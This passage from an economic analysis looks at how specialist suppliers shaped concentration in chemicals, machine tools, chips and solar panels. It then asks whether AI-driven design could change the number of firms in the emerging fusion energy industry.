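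Chemical companies also licensed processes to their competitors, and Arora and Gambardella think the contractors gave them a reason to. Suppose a newcomer would cost an established company $30 million a year in lost profit, and would pay up to $20 million a year for a licence. If nobody else has a suitable process, the company refuses and keeps its $30 million. But if a contractor offers a similar process for $15 million, the newcomer will enter anyway. The established company loses $30 million either way, so it gains by offering its own licence for slightly less than $15 million. A turbine maker that guards its design rules today would face the same choice if an AI provider could sell similar knowledge to a newcomer.

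Patents didn't prevent this competition. A patent protected one version of a process, but a rival could often develop another that used different raw materials or operating conditions.

The evidence on entry mostly fits this account. In work that Arora and Gambardella cite, Marvin Lieberman found that licensing was less common for chemicals with few producers, and that fewer companies entered where producers restricted licensing. Across 24 product markets, prices fell faster where outsiders held patents. These are correlations, and something else, such as slow growth, may have reduced both licensing and entry in some markets.

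Contractors sold mainly to small companies in rich countries and to companies in poorer ones. *Division of Labor and the Transmission of Growth* (Arora, Fosfuri and Gambardella, 1997) estimates, from data on investments in chemical plants in developing countries during the 1980s, that one more specialised supplier of a given process would have raised expected investment there by $100 million to $200 million. The increase was larger for mature processes and larger countries. A later version, *Specialized technology suppliers, international spillovers and investment* (Arora, Fosfuri and Gambardella, 2001), attributes the effect to better access to technology and lower investment costs.

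The number of suppliers depended mainly on the size of the industry in rich countries, so it wasn't simply a response to demand in poor countries. But a process that became more attractive everywhere could have drawn in both more suppliers and more investment.

In 1999, an Indian company opened what was then the world's largest new refinery without having to invent any refining technology, though it still had to find about $6 billion to build it. Contractors let companies with money but little expertise enter the industry, but did much less for companies without money.

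Good figures on the contractors' earnings are scarce, so it is harder to establish where the profit went. Prices fell faster where outsiders held patents, which suggests that customers received much of the gain. Arora and Gambardella also write that the rapid spread of technology made the industry mature sooner, which led to widespread restructuring in the United States and Europe in the 1980s.

American antitrust policy played a large part in this openness. An agreement with the British company ICI had given Du Pont exclusive American access to ICI's technology, including polyethylene. After the Second World War, ICI licensed polyethylene to other companies too, because it feared antitrust action. Similar pressure led Du Pont to license nylon to a Monsanto joint venture in 1951.

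The US government required companies in its wartime synthetic rubber programme to share what they learned, which helped new firms enter the industry after the war. But some participants kept separate research groups so that they wouldn't have to share those groups' discoveries. Manufacturers might do the same if an AI provider offered each of them a model trained on everyone's records.

### Fanuc and the machine-tool builders

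A machine tool cuts or shapes metal, and its numerical controller is a small computer that directs each movement. The Japanese company Fanuc began as a research project inside Fujitsu in 1956 and became a separate company in 1972. It lost money on controllers until 1965, partly because it accepted too many custom orders. It then developed standard modules that could be combined in more than 60 million ways, according to *Growth trajectory of a firm* (Shibata, 2021). This let Fanuc mass-produce the parts and still give each machine-tool builder a controller that suited its machine.

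Estimates of Fanuc's market share vary, but all are high. Shibata puts it at close to half of the world market. Japan Industry News' *Japanese Machinery Industry* (2016) gives 50 to 60 percent, down from 65 percent. Buyers had even less choice in Taiwan, where Fanuc and Mitsubishi Electric supplied more than 85 percent of machine tool controllers around 2010, according to Taiwan Today.

There were still many builders buying these controllers. *Machine Tools* (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg, 2020) reports that no builder has even 5 percent of the world market and that most employ fewer than a thousand people. If so, the Herfindahl index for machine tools must be below 500, while the index for controllers is at least 2,500 from Fanuc's half of the market alone.

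Customers need many different machine tools, so a builder gains little from being very large. Within a single market segment, buyers can often choose among 10 to 30 models. Taiwan's machine-tool industry has more than 1,400 manufacturers, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, although that figure includes companies that make only parts.

Fanuc earned much higher margins than its customers. Its profit before tax was 37 percent of sales in the year to March 1986 and 28 percent a year later, after sales fell sharply (CNN Money, 1987). Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg estimate that a typical mid-sized builder keeps 10 to 15 percent of sales after tax. Fanuc's after-tax profit, a fairer comparison, was about 19 percent of sales in the year to March 2026, based on figures in The Shashi's *Fanuc*, a company history.

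Fanuc's operating margin fell from 40.8 percent in the year to March 2015 to 19.9 percent in the year to March 2025, according to Finboard's *FANUC CORPORATION*. But these figures cover the whole company, which also makes robots and other machines. The division that sells controllers accounted for only 24 percent of sales in the latest financial year, according to Envalith. The margins from the 1980s are probably better evidence about controllers, because controllers were then a larger part of the business.

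A specialist with a high margin, such as Fanuc, can be the most profitable company in its industry while most of the industry's profit goes to its customers. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 December 1985* (1985), Siemens estimated that a controller made up 6 to 18 percent of a machine tool's cost. Suppose a builder sells a machine for $200,000 and pays $24,000 for the controller. If the controller's maker keeps 20 percent of its price, it earns $4,800. If the builder keeps 12.5 percent of the machine's price, it earns $25,000. On 1,000 machines, the builders earn $25 million in total and the controller makers earn $4.8 million. But a controller maker with half the market earns $2.4 million, while a builder with 4 percent earns $1 million.

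The Shashi attributes much of the builders' trust in Fanuc to its decision not to make machine tools itself. The company later made an exception for the Robodrill, a compact machine that cuts metal phone cases, which became a huge success after 2010. Fanuc's customers stayed in business, but the case shows that a supplier may enter its customers' market when one product becomes valuable enough.

Successful machine-tool builders could still lose ground when controllers were widely available. The United States was the world's largest producer of machine tools in the early 1980s and had developed computer control. *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994) found that by the end of the decade, US production was less than half that of Japanese and German firms. Shibata thinks Japanese builders gained because they left the controllers to Fanuc and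 concentrated on improving the rest of the machine. Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg give more weight to government policy, including support for training, research and long-term lending.

Under a 1975 agreement, Siemens had the exclusive right to sell Fanuc's controllers in the European common market, where it also sold its own. Without competition between the two brands, European builders had less bargaining power than their Japanese rivals, who could buy directly from Fanuc. In 1985, the European Commission fined each company 1 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) over the agreement.

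### Chip design software and foundries

Design software turns the code that describes a chip into a layout of components and wires, then checks whether the chip will be fast enough and how much power it will use. Akimitsu found that the three largest suppliers of this software have 74 percent of the market.

A designer also needs to know what a factory can make. Chip factories provide a set of rules and measurements, such as how close together two wires can be and how quickly each kind of transistor switches. The software applies the rules, so a designer can send a finished file to a factory without knowing how the factory carries out each step. This made it possible to separate design from manufacturing. TSMC, founded in 1987, became the leading foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other companies).

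Far more companies could then design chips. By 2023, China alone had more than 3,000 chip design companies. Many are small, and most advanced chips are still expensive to design, but none of these companies needs its own factory.

Advanced chip manufacturing, by contrast, became more concentrated. In the early 2000s, about 25 companies could make the most advanced chips of the time. Two decades later, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. The cost of an advanced factory had risen from a few billion dollars to $20 billion or more.

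The simple entry model from the discussion of new manufacturers predicts a smaller decline. If the market tripled while the fixed cost rose tenfold, the number of companies would fall by 45 percent, from 25 to about 14. Sutton's argument about quality may explain much of the difference. Buyers pay far more for the fastest and most efficient chips, so a manufacturer that falls one generation behind loses its most profitable orders and has less money for its next factory.

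Separating design from manufacturing probably also contributed. A company that designed its own chips no longer needed enough sales to fill a factory, because a foundry could combine orders from many designers. AMD, for example, gave up its factories in 2009 and now buys its advanced chips from TSMC. Cheap access to shared factories helped designers compete, but it also removed a reason to keep their own.

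The software suppliers are very profitable, but they receive only a small part of the industry's revenue. Synopsys, one of the largest, had sales of about £4.7 billion in 2023, equal to about 1 percent of world chip sales. TSMC keeps more than 40 percent of its much larger revenue as operating profit, and the most successful designers, such as Nvidia, have kept an even larger share. The current shortage of advanced chips has increased these profits, but TSMC was highly profitable before it began.

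A specialist with a strong position could still harm its customers. When Synopsys agreed to buy the simulation company Ansys for about $35 billion, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the merged company might make its programs work badly with rivals' programs. The CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025) concluded that the company would lose more than it gained by doing this. Chip designers choose what they consider the best program for each stage, and many would switch if a supplier made this harder.

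The CMA was more worried about three kinds of specialised software in which Synopsys and Ansys competed directly. New suppliers would need years of research and rare expertise to enter those markets. The European Commission had the same concern and required the companies to sell the overlapping businesses (*Commission approves Synopsys' acquisition of Ansys subject to conditions*). Manufacturers that use AI would be in a similarly strong position if they could combine models from several providers, but a much weaker one if a single provider's model handled everything from the first sketch to the test results.

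### Complete production lines for solar panels

Making a solar panel involves four main stages, which different companies may handle: purifying silicon, forming it into blocks called ingots and slicing them into thin wafers, turning the wafers into cells that produce electricity, and joining the cells into panels. For the later stages, equipment makers in Europe and elsewhere sold turnkey lines, complete sets of machines that a new company could install and run with little experience. They also trained the buyer's engineers.

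China's share of world solar cell and panel production rose from 1.6 percent in 2003 to about 30 percent in 2007. *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010) compares the stages. The plant costs in the table are for similar capacities, enough for roughly 100 megawatts of panels a year.

| Stage | Suppliers of turnkey lines, 2009 | Cost of a plant, 2007 | Herfindahl index, 2007 | Share of the industry's profit, 2007 |
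|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Not counted | $140 million | 1,900 | 41% |
| Ingots and wafers | 1 for ingots, 9 for wafers | $95 million | 2,400 | 41% |
| Cells | 15 | $125 million | 400 | 11% |
| Panels | 26 | $25 million | Under 400 | 7% |

Cell and panel makers together accounted for 60 percent of a panel's cost but earned only 18 percent of the profit. Silicon makers accounted for 13 percent of the cost and earned 41 percent of the profit. Silicon was in short supply at the time, so their share of the profit was probably higher than in a normal year.

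The equipment makers also spread know-how from one customer to another. Large panel makers worked with them to improve the production process. Some agreements kept the results exclusive for a time, but the equipment makers could later offer the improvements to everyone. An AI provider could do this faster, because it can update every customer's software at once.

China's success in solar came from skilled people as well as turnkey lines. Shi Zhengrong, who founded Suntech, then China's largest solar company, had studied and worked in Australia. At the three largest Chinese companies, 61 percent of board members had studied or worked abroad. Employees moved between companies so often that the nine largest agreed not to hire each other's skilled staff.

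Governments helped too. Subsidies in Germany, Japan and Spain created most of the early demand, and Chinese local governments encouraged companies to start production. Nahm (2023) argues that China's central government responded to local governments more than it guided them. Without this support, far fewer companies might have bought production lines, however easy the lines were to use.

New companies could also start fairly small. Suntech opened its first line, with a capacity of 10 megawatts, in 2002. A week later, Germany's SolarWorld opened a 30-megawatt turnkey line that cost €40 million, according to *Revisiting the history books*.

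So many companies entered that few could keep the gains. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Suntech's gross profit fell from $129.7 million in the third quarter of 2008 to $3.6 million in the fourth. The financial crisis was one cause, and Spain soon made matters worse by limiting new solar installations. A Suntech executive said in PV Tech's *Point taken* that more than 50 Chinese solar manufacturers had closed by 2012. Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013.

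Better machines, larger factories and cheaper silicon helped cut the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels from about $5 a watt in 2000 to $0.60 in 2014. Most of the lasting gain therefore went to panel buyers.

The equipment makers sold about $30 billion of equipment to Chinese companies during the boom, but they suffered when their customers stopped expanding. The German supplier centrotherm got into serious trouble in 2012. Chinese companies had also begun to make individual machines at lower prices. An AI provider that charges for continued use would depend less on new factories than centrotherm did, so it might keep earning from manufacturers that had stopped expanding.

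### What determined the number of manufacturers

| Industry | Specialists | Manufacturers | Entry | Where the profit went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Many competing contractors | Many worldwide, but few for some products | Easier for small companies and in poorer countries | Much of the gain to customers through lower prices |
| Machine tools | Fanuc with about half the market, and a few others | Many, none with 5 percent | Builders in East Asia grew while American ones declined | Highest margins for Fanuc, but more profit in total for builders |
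| Chips | Three software firms with 74 percent | Three for the most advanced chips | Much easier for designers, very hard for manufacturers | Mainly to leading designers and TSMC |
| Solar panels | 15 suppliers of turnkey lines for cells, 26 for panels | Many | Very rapid, especially in China | To silicon and wafer makers in 2007, later to buyers of panels |

Machine tools and chips fit the hypothesis best. In both industries, a few suppliers sold to almost everyone, but a machine-tool builder can start with a modest workshop, while a maker of advanced chips needs many billions of dollars. Chemicals fit only if "affordable" means affordable relative to the size of the market. A $6 billion refinery is expensive, but the world buys enough fuel to support hundreds of refineries.

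The solar industry doesn't fit this pattern as well. A cell plant cost more than a wafer plant of similar capacity, yet cell production was far less concentrated. A company could buy a working cell line, but growing good ingots for wafers took experience that few suppliers sold. Data on four stages of production in a single year are too limited to prove it, but they suggest that the cost of a plant matters less when newcomers also lack the knowledge to run it.

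Chip manufacturing supports this interpretation. ASML and other equipment makers sell their machines to several manufacturers, but a company that bought the same machines as TSMC couldn't match its output. TSMC's engineers have spent decades learning how to combine hundreds of steps so that most of the chips work, and neither the machines nor chip design software contains that knowledge.

An AI provider's effect on manufacturing therefore depends on which knowledge it sells. If it sells only turbine designs, the turbine industry could come to resemble the chip industry, with many designers sending designs to a few foundries. If it could also teach a new foundry how to cast single-crystal blades, the industry might become more like solar, although the new foundry would still need expensive equipment, tests and approval. Machine shops already resemble machine-tool builders, so a dominant AI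 supplier could earn high margins from them without reducing their number.

The hypothesis also assumes that specialists sell to everyone. Whether they did often depended on competition or the law. UOP gave refiners an alternative to licensing a process from a competitor, and antitrust policy pushed chemical companies to share their processes. An AI provider that owned a turbine maker would have more reason to refuse to sell to the turbine maker's rivals than UOP or Synopsys had to refuse any customer.

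Having many manufacturers may also have made specialists possible, not only the reverse. Arora and Gambardella point out that specialists do best when a market has many buyers, not just when it is large. If a design tool costs $50 million to develop, two companies that each build 50 plants can each develop their own for $1 million per plant. If 100 companies each build one plant, none can afford to develop the tool alone, but a specialist can sell it to all of them. The same reasoning could explain why the three largest turbine makers still design their own machines.

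Machine tools show that a few specialists can supply designs to an industry with many manufacturers. The four industries can't show how often this happens, or separate the specialists' effect from the effects of subsidies, trade and growing demand. They also aren't a random sample, because all four are well known for having specialists that remained suppliers for decades. If a design firm had bought its customers and started manufacturing, people would now remember it as a manufacturer, and it would be easy to leave out of this kind of comparison.

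## Fusion energy: many companies or a few designs?

Chemical contractors and solar equipment makers sold designs that already worked, but nobody has built a working fusion power station yet. The industry therefore hasn't settled on a design, and AI could still influence which designs survive and who owns them.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the sun does. The nuclei repel each other, so a machine has to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees Celsius and hold it together long enough for many nuclei to join. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak uses strong magnets to hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Physicists have studied tokamaks for decades, but the plasma in them can suddenly become unstable. A stellarator has a twisted magnetic field that keeps the plasma steadier, but its magnets are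 harder to design and build. Other machines use lasers or electrical pulses to squeeze a little fuel very quickly, and have to repeat this over and over. Companies pursue different machines because nobody knows which of these problems is cheapest to solve.

In December 2022, lasers at the US National Ignition Facility made a fuel capsule release more energy than they had delivered to it. But the whole facility used roughly 100 times as much energy, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*. Shankland (2026) acknowledged in August, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that no other machine had produced net fusion energy.

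### The companies and their money

The Fusion Industry Association (FIA), the main trade group, surveyed 56 companies for its 2026 report, up from 23 in 2021. Six companies joined in the past year and three withdrew, according to a summary by Britain's Nuclear Industry Association. Half of the 56 are American, and Britain, Germany and China have four each. Of the companies, 48 percent work on magnetic machines such as tokamaks and stellarators, 21 percent work on machines that compress the fuel, and 14 percent combine the two approaches. The American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) gives a wider count of 77 companies by September 2025.

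Fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, 69 percent more than the year before (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026). That brought their total to $14.24 billion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) then raised another $1 billion (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). The table combines CFS's new total with The Next Web's figures from June.

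| Company | What it is building | Money raised | Share of $15.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | Tokamak | $4.0 billion | 26% |
| TAE Technologies | Plasma that particle beams help to sustain | $1.8 billion | 12% |
| Helion | Machine that collides and squeezes two rings of plasma | $1.5 billion | 10% |
| Pacific Fusion | Machine that squeezes fuel with electrical pulses | About $1 billion | 7% |
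| Shine Technologies | Fusion neutron sources, first for medical and industrial uses | About $1 billion | 7% |

These five companies have about 61 percent of the money. In 2021, four companies had 85 percent, the FIA's chief executive, Andrew Holland, said in 第一财经's *全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化* (2026). Nobody sells fusion electricity yet, so there are no market shares to compare, but the Herfindahl index can be calculated from shares of funding instead. It was at least 1,800 in 2021 and is now a little over 1,000, so funding has become less concentrated. CFS puts its own share at about 30 percent, which implies a smaller total and an index of about 1,400, still below the 2021 level.

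The fusion industry may not stay spread across so many companies. The companies told the Fusion Industry Association (FIA) that they would each need $2.7 billion, on average, to make a power plant commercially viable. If that average held for all 56, they would need about $151 billion, ten times what the industry has raised. The money raised so far would be enough for five of them. The FIA's 2025 report had already predicted "some consolidation, with a smaller number of market leaders emerging", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*.

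### AI at Commonwealth Fusion Systems

CFS, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC. It expects SPARC to produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, more than ten times the power used to heat the plasma. SPARC was about 75 percent complete in June and still under construction in October. CFS plans to follow it with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia due to supply the grid in the early 2030s.

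Before each pulse of plasma, SPARC's operators will have to choose the magnet currents, fuel supply and heating. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes how AI could help by repeatedly changing these settings in TORAX, a simulator that predicts how heat, current and particles will move through the plasma. This lets CFS run millions of virtual experiments before it switches SPARC on.

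DeepMind is also training AI to control the plasma while it burns. The system tries different actions in simulation and gets a reward for good results, such as more fusion power within the machine's limits. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center have already used this method to shape the plasma in a real tokamak. On SPARC, one task would be to sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that no part of the wall gets too hot.

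TORAX is open source, so competitors of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) can use it too. CFS invests in its development and other research groups contribute to it, according to CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next*. An improvement that CFS pays for could help Tokamak Energy, a British rival. DeepMind and CFS don't say in their announcements who will own the operating plans and control systems they develop for SPARC. Commercial Fusion points out that DeepMind is helping to model and run the machine, not changing its core design. CFS developed the powerful magnets, which it considers its main innovation, before the partnership.

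In January, CFS announced that it was also building a digital twin (a detailed computer copy) of SPARC with Siemens and Nvidia. CFS already uses Siemens programs to create and catalogue its designs, according to World Nuclear News' *CFS accelerates commercial fusion with Siemens, NVIDIA*. Nvidia's software combines these designs with conventional and AI models of the physics. CFS told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's system is like a co-pilot and the twin like a virtual aeroplane. Siemens also supplies software for the factory where CFS makes its components, according to the American Nuclear Society's *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin*. Siemens and Nvidia own their programs but sell them to many companies, and CFS still decides what to build.

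The US government is now paying for a more ambitious version of the twin. CFS leads the project, and its partners include Nvidia, DeepMind, the chip software company Synopsys and four national laboratories. They want to forecast a complete pulse in under 20 minutes, fast enough to help choose the settings for the next one. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, stresses that this is a target, and that the partners will first test their methods on an existing machine. Once SPARC is running, the twin will compare each forecast with the actual pulse and correct itself. CFS will then have a model that has learned from its own machine, which open-source software doesn't provide.

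### Stellarators, lasers and public computing

Design software matters even more for stellarators, because engineers need a computer to find magnet shapes that produce the right twisted field. Thea Energy, which came out of a government laboratory in Princeton, wants to avoid these complicated shapes by using many simple, flat magnets, with software adjusting the current in each one to create the twist. Software would then take over part of a difficult manufacturing job. If this works, better design will have replaced a scarce input, which is the main exception to the argument that cheap design makes factories more valuable. Figures for how much AI contributes to Thea's design are hard to find. The company raised $100 million in May and plans to start building its demonstration machine, Eos, next year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fusion Startup Thea Raises $100 Million to Build Prototype*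 (2026).

Public laboratories are developing AI for other parts of the problem. The University of Rochester has a government award to design laser fusion experiments with AI, according to the Laboratory for Laser Energetics' *LLE selected for DOE Genesis Mission award to advance AI-driven fusion research*. Berkeley Lab is building digital twins of superconducting magnets to make the magnets more reliable. The Genesis Mission funds both projects, as well as CFS's twin. It supported 297 projects in fusion and other sciences in its first year, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

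Britain and the United States are also linking two of their fusion computing systems, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). Like open-weight models, these shared systems could limit what a private AI provider charges smaller companies.

### What AI cannot supply by itself

SPARC's magnets contain a thin superconducting tape that carries large currents without resistance. A test magnet that CFS ran in 2021 used 267 kilometres of it. SPARC needs 18 larger magnets of this type, so even if each used only as much tape as the test magnet, they would need about 4,800 kilometres in total. AI could help tape factories waste less, but manufacturers would still have to make the tape and wind it into magnets.

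The reactor walls are a harder problem. Most companies plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, which releases neutrons with about seven times the energy of typical neutrons from a fission reactor. These neutrons knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal and make it brittle. No existing facility produces enough of them to test years of damage, but one being built in Spain should. In the FIA's 2026 survey, 64 percent of companies named neutron-resistant materials as a major challenge in the short term. AI can propose a new alloy in hours, but finding out how well it lasts takes years of use, as with turbine coatings.

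Tritium is scarce. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, while estimates of the world's civilian stock are around 25 to 30 kilograms. Plants that use tritium will therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. A plant that makes 5 percent more than it burns would have a surplus of 2.8 kilograms a year. If a new plant needs 5 kilograms to start, building up that much would take almost two years, or longer after allowing for radioactive decay. Fuel could therefore limit how fast the industry grows, however good the design. Helion and TAE plan to avoid buying tritium by using other fuels, which are harder to burn.

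More ordinary parts are already in short supply. The FIA's 2026 supply chain report, described in a second summary by the Nuclear Industry Association, draws on 25 fusion companies and 67 suppliers. Power systems and their components were in short supply for 48 percent of respondents, equipment for managing heat for 44 percent, and vacuum vessels for 32 percent. Among fusion companies, 48 percent expect trouble with fuel systems in future. Among suppliers, 69 percent said they couldn't see far enough ahead to plan their investments. Suppliers won't build factories for machines that may never work, and this may delay the machines.

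Only six companies have agreements for a site, and four more are evaluating options. Licensing should be easier than for fission, because US nuclear regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like conventional reactors. A company still has to show that it can handle tritium and radioactive waste safely. It also has to compete with the builders of data centres and gas plants for welders, electricians and crane operators.

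### Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Helion

AI companies are more important to fusion as investors and customers than as designers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has owned part of CFS since 2021. Google increased its investment in 2025 and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first ARC plant, half of its planned output. *Google Invests in $468-Million Funding Round for German Fusion Group* (Proctor, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google also joined the energy company RWE in a €411 million funding round for Proxima Fusion, a German stellarator company. Google therefore has stakes in two competing kinds of machine.

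Google's power purchase could turn out to be worth more than its AI work. If CFS's ARC plant runs 90 percent of the time, Google's 200 megawatts will supply about 1.6 million megawatt-hours a year. Google would then save about $16 million a year for every $10 per megawatt-hour that the agreed price is below the price of other clean power. CFS benefits too, because a guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow money for the plant.

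Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its co-founder, are investors in Helion. Altman left Helion's board early in 2026 as OpenAI and Helion began to explore working together "at significant scale" (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). The companies don't seem to have announced a deal since. Altman still owned part of Helion in October, so if OpenAI bought Helion's electricity, he would have an interest in both sides of the contract. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI is designing Helion's machine.

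Helion has a 2023 agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, and another to develop a 500-megawatt plant with the steelmaker Nucor. It is building its first power plant, Orion, in Washington state. In September, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was quietly hedging on when it would sell electricity. A week later, Helion raised the size of its latest funding round to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026). The US government plans to invest another $175 million, the Commerce Department's largest commitment to a single fusion company, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026).

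Bezos has long invested in the Canadian company General Fusion, which would be an obvious customer or takeover target for Prometheus, but neither company has announced such a plan. For now, these investments and contracts have given more designs a chance, because AI companies want electricity and don't much care which design produces it.

### Could AI bring more designs to market?

If cheaper design helps physical firms, as supporters of this view argue, more of the 56 companies should get as far as a power plant. How much AI helps depends on whether it only makes design cheaper or also replaces prototypes. Suppose a company needs $2.7 billion, with $300 million for design and $800 million for each of three machines (two prototypes and a first plant). If AI cuts the design cost by three quarters, the total falls by only 8 percent, and the $15.2 billion raised so far would pay for six companies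 instead of five. If simulations also became good enough to skip one prototype, the total would fall to less than $1.7 billion, and the same money would pay for nine.

The largest saving would therefore come from building fewer machines rather than employing fewer engineers. But a company can skip a prototype only if investors and regulators trust the simulation, and they have little reason to trust it until someone has run a similar machine. Tokamaks have an advantage because researchers have decades of measurements from them. AI trained on those measurements could help CFS and Tokamak Energy more than companies with unusual machines, which would reduce the variety of designs.

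Even designs that work may not all find buyers. A customer can't tell which machine produced its electricity, so a plant that must charge $90 per megawatt-hour will lose to one that can charge $60. Several designs could survive if they suited different uses, such as powering a city from a large plant or a steel mill from a small one beside it. They could also coexist for years if demand for power stayed so high that no single designer could meet it.

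### One design that everyone licenses

The fission industry ended up with one dominant type of reactor and several companies that could design it. About 70 percent of the world's power reactors are pressurised-water reactors, a type that Westinghouse developed in the United States. France built its first large series under a Westinghouse licence, but by the 1980s its engineers had enough experience to develop their own versions. The view that AI providers will take over engineering implies a different outcome for fusion, in which a very capable model would find the best machine and everyone else would pay to use it.

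A licensed fusion design could have a similar effect on the number of firms and on income. Suppose 100 companies each own one 400-megawatt plant of the same design and sell electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. At 90 percent availability, each plant takes in about $252 million a year. A 5 percent royalty from all 100 plants would earn the designer $1.26 billion a year. The Herfindahl index would be 10,000 for design but only 100 for power generation. The plants' owners would receive the other 95 percent of the revenue and use it to pay their lenders, suppliers and staff.

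The designer in this example would more likely be a fusion company than an AI provider. CFS owns its magnet technology and will have the first measurements from SPARC. DeepMind would come closer to owning the best design if several companies let it learn from their machines and it kept the resulting model private. But its main fusion software is open source, and investing in Proxima doesn't by itself give Google the right to use Proxima's data. If Google used its stakes to negotiate such rights, DeepMind would be much more likely to own the best design.

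### Makers of tape, walls and fuel systems

Component makers could gain whichever design wins, as turbine and transformer makers have from data centres. Tokamaks and many stellarators need superconducting tape, and almost every machine needs large power supplies. If AI made ten designs work at once, ten companies would compete for the same tape and vacuum vessels. Holland expects the country "with the strongest, most integrated supply chain" to win the fusion race, rather than the one that gets there first.

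Suppliers can't make much money from fusion yet. About half of the world's private fusion companies reported their spending, which came to $538 million in 2025 and was expected to reach $681 million in 2026. Even if suppliers kept 20 percent of the 2026 total as profit, they would share only $136 million. Investors also prefer companies that build whole machines, at least for now. Kyoto Fusioneering, a Japanese company that specialises in components and fuel systems, has raised $191 million, less than 5 percent of what CFS has.

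The shortages may not last, either. In the supply chain survey, 70 percent of fusion companies said more established suppliers were moving into fusion, and 75 percent of suppliers had invested in new capacity in the past year, in amounts from $30,000 to $65 million. Fusion companies can also make scarce parts themselves, as CFS does with its magnets, and more than half plan to develop some of their fuel technology in-house. The best-placed suppliers would be those with products that take many years to prove, such as a wall material that has already survived in a reactor.

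### Signs that would tell the three views apart

No commercial fusion plant exists, so none of these views has had a real test. The table shows what to expect under each view once the first plants open.

| | Many designs succeed | Everyone licenses one design | Component makers gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines on the market** | Different kinds sell power at similar prices | One kind is much cheaper, and rivals abandon their own | Could be one kind or many |
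| **AI contracts** | Companies can switch between similar tools | One provider or designer has exclusive data and charges royalties | AI is cheap and matters little to profits |
| **Orders for parts** | Suppliers expand as fast as their customers | The designer chooses approved suppliers | Customers pay deposits and wait years |
| **Highest profits** | No group stands out for long | The owner of the design | Suppliers of a few scarce parts |

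A company could fit more than one column. If CFS licensed ARC and also sold its magnets to every licensee, it would be both the dominant designer and a component maker. Profits alone would then be a poor guide, and it would matter whether licensees could buy equally good magnets elsewhere.

SPARC's first pulses should provide some evidence years before any plant sells electricity. If the digital twin predicts them accurately from older tokamaks' data, other companies may be able to skip prototypes too, and more designs could reach the market. If it needs thousands of SPARC's own pulses to forecast accurately, CFS will have a lead that its rivals can't close by renting a better model. They would have to build their own machine or persuade CFS to share its measurements.
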